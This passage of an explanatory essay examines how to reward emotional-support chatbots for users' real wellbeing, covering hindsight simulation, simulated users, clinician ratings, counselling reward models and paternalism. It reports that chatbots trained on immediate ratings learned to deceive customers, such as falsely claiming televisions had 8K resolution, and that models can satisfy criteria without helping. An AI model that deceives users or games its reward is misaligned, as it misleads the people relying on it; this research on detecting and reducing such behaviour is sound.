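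The most direct remedy is to ask users how they are doing instead of what they thought of the chatbot. The panicking presenter could report their distress before the conversation and again the next day. The second report would reflect delayed effects, as well as help that went unnoticed, because the presenter can report feeling calmer without knowing why.

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) describes a reward based on similar reports. People seeking support had rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after a conversation. The researchers showed a language model ten of these conversations with both ratings, then had it predict the final rating for a new one. The reward is therefore based on how people's distress changed rather than on their opinion of the supporter. But people gave the second rating as soon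 as the conversation ended, and the reward for new conversations is only a model's prediction.

Distress often falls without help, so a developer would have to randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and compare average distress between the groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 people per version, which is feasible for a popular chatbot. But the result would show only which version was better on average, and a reward model has to score individual replies.

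Dropout can reverse a comparison based on follow-up distress scores. Suppose one version of a system leaves 80 of 100 users with a score of 4 and the other 20 with a score of 8, so the average is 4.8. A second version leaves everyone at 4.5. If the 20 most distressed users never answer the follow-up, the first version's average drops to 4.0 and it appears better. Almost all of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back weeks later, but they had signed up for a study, and ordinary users may ignore a message asking how they feel.

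The company would also have to store intimate conversations and later reports of people's moods, and link the two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a much narrower record. OpenAI keeps short notes about earlier signs of serious risk for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Tracking ordinary distress would require far more data about far more people. A panel of volunteers would reduce the privacy problem, though volunteers may differ from other users.

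### Showing the evaluator what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences of a conversation instead of waiting for them. The evaluator sees a likely outcome before judging the chatbot. They tested this on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see each product's features, so the customer asks it questions, decides whether to buy, and then learns whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

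Evaluating a chatbot right after the conversation gives it an incentive to exaggerate, because customers are more satisfied when their hopes are high. With simulated hindsight, a model generates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the value of customers' decisions fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and value. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

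| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first rating barely reflected the difference between the chatbots. Hindsight training on shopping alone also led to slightly lower scores on a standard sycophancy test than ordinary training did (0.667 against 0.700).

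The method handles timing well in shopping, where the outcome can depend on a simple fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Emotional support is harder to simulate. To simulate the presenter's next morning, a model has to predict whether a warm chat or a practice run helps more. Most laypeople believe that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, and a model trained on their writing may reproduce this belief by simulating the relief. The evaluator would then see an outcome based on a common but mistaken belief.

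Simulation lets an evaluator compare how the same evening turns out after two different replies, which no real user can do. The comparison is only as accurate as the model that simulates both outcomes.

### Simulated users and their moods

Researchers who train chatbots for emotional support have mostly used simulated users. An early example, *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023), based part of the reward on how positive a reply was compared with the user's next message. Later methods simulate whole conversations.

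Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a language model simulate users, each with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the user felt, and the final score was the reward for training. Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with the same kind of simulated user.

Other methods try to reward replies that help later in the conversation. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, simulate the rest of the conversation after each candidate reply, until a critic model rates the user's problem as resolved or the conversation reaches its maximum length. Replies that lead to quicker solutions score higher. If the critic rates the problem as fully resolved after two turns, the reply scores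 0.75, compared with 0.56 after eight. They use these scores to train a reward model that predicts which replies will lead to a solution.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs for understanding, validation and encouragement met. A reply earns credit for reducing this distance immediately and for later progress, so a question that seems useless at first can earn credit for progress three turns later. *EIBench* (2026) also credits individual turns when they leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes later scores back to earlier turns, but those scores come from a model that judges how empathetic, informative, natural and strategic the replies are.

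These methods supply the missing comparison because several replies can start from the same point. They can also represent mixed needs by giving simulated users different intentions. They are less useful for measuring later effects. Conversations in the work by Wang and colleagues last at most ten turns, so they can show a reply's effect a few messages later but not the next morning. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to testing lasting support by interrupting simulated conversations with bad news. For example, a user who regrets past choices might meet more successful relatives at a family gathering. The paper measures whether the user's mood recovers, but uses these measures to evaluate chatbots, not to train them.

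A simulated user's mood may be just another rating. Wang and colleagues describe their score as a proxy for simulated user satisfaction. The model playing the presenter has learned from text how people react to replies, so it may respond warmly to sympathy and overlook a subtle improvement to the slides, as a real presenter might. The score correlates with a questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but neither correlation shows that people are less distressed a day later.

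The score also depends on which model judges the replies. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested the method of Wang and colleagues with three newer judges. The trained model scored 47, 53 and 65 out of 100, compared with 9, 8 and 32 for the untrained model. The improvement was large with all three judges, so it wasn't due only to the quirks of one judge. The judges could still share a bias towards replies that sound caring.

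Simulated users are often too easy to help. *PatientAct* (2026) found that existing simulations keep a character consistent fairly well but are worse at disclosing information at a natural pace and pushing back convincingly. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), an automated judge gave chatbots lower scores when the simulated users were more varied. Two graduate students in clinical psychology read 60 of the conversations and mostly saw a larger drop. *The Average Patient* (2026) points out that earlier tests of simulated patients check whether a transcript looks plausible but don't compare the simulated patients' answers with real people's.

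### Clinicians' judgements and written criteria

Clinicians may recognise help or harm that users miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with an update to GPT-5 by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, and advising the company. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

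The table compares the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians, and with the previous GPT-5, as judged by automated tests on difficult conversations:

| | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Replies that met OpenAI's criteria, previous GPT-5 | Replies that met OpenAI's criteria, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
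| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its criteria became 65 to 80% less common in real use. This reflects how often the model followed the criteria, and OpenAI did not report whether users were better off.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of replies. If they had each called half of the replies desirable at random, they would have agreed on 50%, so they shared a standard to some extent. A reward model trained on one clinician's judgements would sometimes give high scores to replies that another clinician would reject.

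Experts notice some things that ordinary raters miss. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared chatbot personas and found that a friend-like one endorsed users' interpretations and moral judgements more often. A majority vote among laypeople caught only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed, and people rated the personas about equally helpful.

Asking raters about long-term benefit may also help. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. They preferred AI advice to popular Reddit comments, and more strongly when they considered long-term benefit. In a second study, Reddit comments polished by an AI came first for overall effectiveness, while polished GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. Changing the question is easy, but raters are still predicting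 the long-term benefit.

The weight given to each written criterion can also change during a conversation. Huang and colleagues trained a model to decide at each turn how much weight to give to understanding, validation and encouragement. A user might need validation early and help with next steps later, so this method addresses mixed needs better than a fixed rubric. It raised scores on three tests, one of which measures the same three qualities. But the model learned to set the weights partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared, so strangers' preferences still shape the reward.

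A chatbot can also satisfy a criterion without becoming much more helpful. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained a small model on scripts from a television drama about therapy, using a reward based on five criteria. The model learned to produce the right emotion label 99% of the time, but this is less impressive because most of the therapist's lines are labelled neutral.

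### Reward models in long courses of counselling

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 reward models and AI judges could recognise good counselling over six sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They took 118 cases from professional sources, textbooks and an artificial dataset. At each point, the "correct" reply was the original counsellor's. The others came from language models told to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client or making them lose hope.

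The model with the best overall score preferred the counsellor's reply to a single faulty one 86% of the time, but picked it out from four faulty ones only 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that pairwise tests overstate how well reward models work. Some drop is inevitable, though, because with four faulty replies the model has four chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes were independent, 86% accuracy on pairs would give only about 56% with four faulty replies.

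On average, the three best reward models and the three best AI judges were better at spotting misbehaviour by the counsellor (86% of pairs) than harmful effects of treatment, such as a loss of motivation (79%). Like users, reward models may therefore be worse at detecting harm that builds up slowly. Giving AI judges reference material about therapy improved their choices a little, but asking them to reason step by step generally made them worse at picking one reply out of five.

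Three licensed practitioners chose the original replies in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 pairs. That is more agreement than OpenAI found, probably because one reply in each pair contained a deliberate fault. Nobody measured whether the original replies had helped the clients, so a perfect score would mean recognising accepted practice and wouldn't show that the practice works. Recognising it is still useful for catching bad replies.

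### Written principles

Developers can also write principles for how a chatbot should treat users' long-term interests and have a model judge replies against them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It allows reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's principles include respecting users' relationships with other people and not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress.

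Principles work best when they rule out something visible in the reply. A judge can tell from the reply alone that a chatbot has discouraged someone from calling a friend. A principle about long-term flourishing is much harder to apply to the presenter, because the judge still has to work out whether sympathy or a practice run would help more. The judge could also get this wrong, as a judge applying the same principle in 1990 might well have done by recommending debriefing.

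### Asking whether the user wants comfort or ideas

A chatbot can ask users what they want. Developers can then include the answer in the reward model's input, so that the model learns separate preferences for users who want comfort and users who want a plan.

Asking users what they need is the most direct remedy for mixed needs, but it works only if they know. In the earlier example with three replies, combining comfort and a plan gave everyone a benefit of 0.8, while the right single reply gave 1 and the wrong one 0. If users' answers match their needs 90% of the time, following them gives an average benefit of 0.9. If they match only 70% of the time, the average falls to 0.7, and the combined reply is better. In the study of stressed dating couples, emotional support also sped up recovery in people who liked it less, so people's preferences may not match their needs.

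Asking a question also takes up a turn, so the reward used by Yang and colleagues, which favours quick solutions, could discourage a chatbot from asking. The method of Zhang and colleagues seems better suited to teaching a chatbot to ask questions.

### The objection from paternalism

Suppose a woman whose father has just died asks a chatbot to listen and not give advice. The developer has evidence that a new perspective helps people recover, so the chatbot offers one anyway.

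She is an adult who has made a reasonable request about her own grief. She may care more about being heard than about feeling better a few days sooner, and a company shouldn't treat that as an error to correct. Even if recovery were all that mattered, the evidence consists of averages from small experiments, which can't show that she is wrong about herself. Experts were also confident about debriefing, and they were wrong. A company may have other motives for steering her, such as avoiding lawsuits, which it can present as concern for her welfare. A chatbot that ignores such a request may also do so for everyone who makes it, and so affect many more people than a friend would.

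One counterargument is that training on ratings also overrides people, because it gives the majority's favourite reply to users who need something else. The developer has to choose a default, and it seems reasonable to choose one that helps people. This justifies using evidence about benefits when users haven't said what they want, but not ignoring the bereaved woman's request.

The case for overriding a request is stronger when someone is in serious danger or has lost touch with reality. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, where going along with the belief could do real harm. But such cases are rare, and they can't justify overriding everyone else's requests. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

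Almost all the women debriefed in Melbourne praised their sessions, so the history of debriefing is not a good argument for trusting ratings either. The problem with debriefing came to light through randomised trials, which is a reason to prefer measured outcomes to both experts' opinions and users' approval.

Consent would remove much of the objection. A developer could explain that the chatbot sometimes challenges people or suggests talking to someone else, and let users turn this off. The choice would have to be easy to find, since few people read long terms of service, especially when they are upset.

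People could also state their preferences when they are calm. A man who worries about his health at night could tell the chatbot one afternoon to reassure him once and then suggest that he go to bed. At two in the morning he would probably ask for more reassurance and give the chatbot a thumbs down for refusing, even though it was following his instruction. Developers could train on such preferences by asking people a week later which of two replies they would want next time. Their answers would still be opinions, though less affected by distress.

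A person who gives an instruction while calm may forget how bad the nights are, so he should be able to change it later. If changes took effect only the next day, he could revise the instruction but not abandon it whenever he felt afraid. But on a night when something really was different, the instruction would still apply even though he no longer wanted it.
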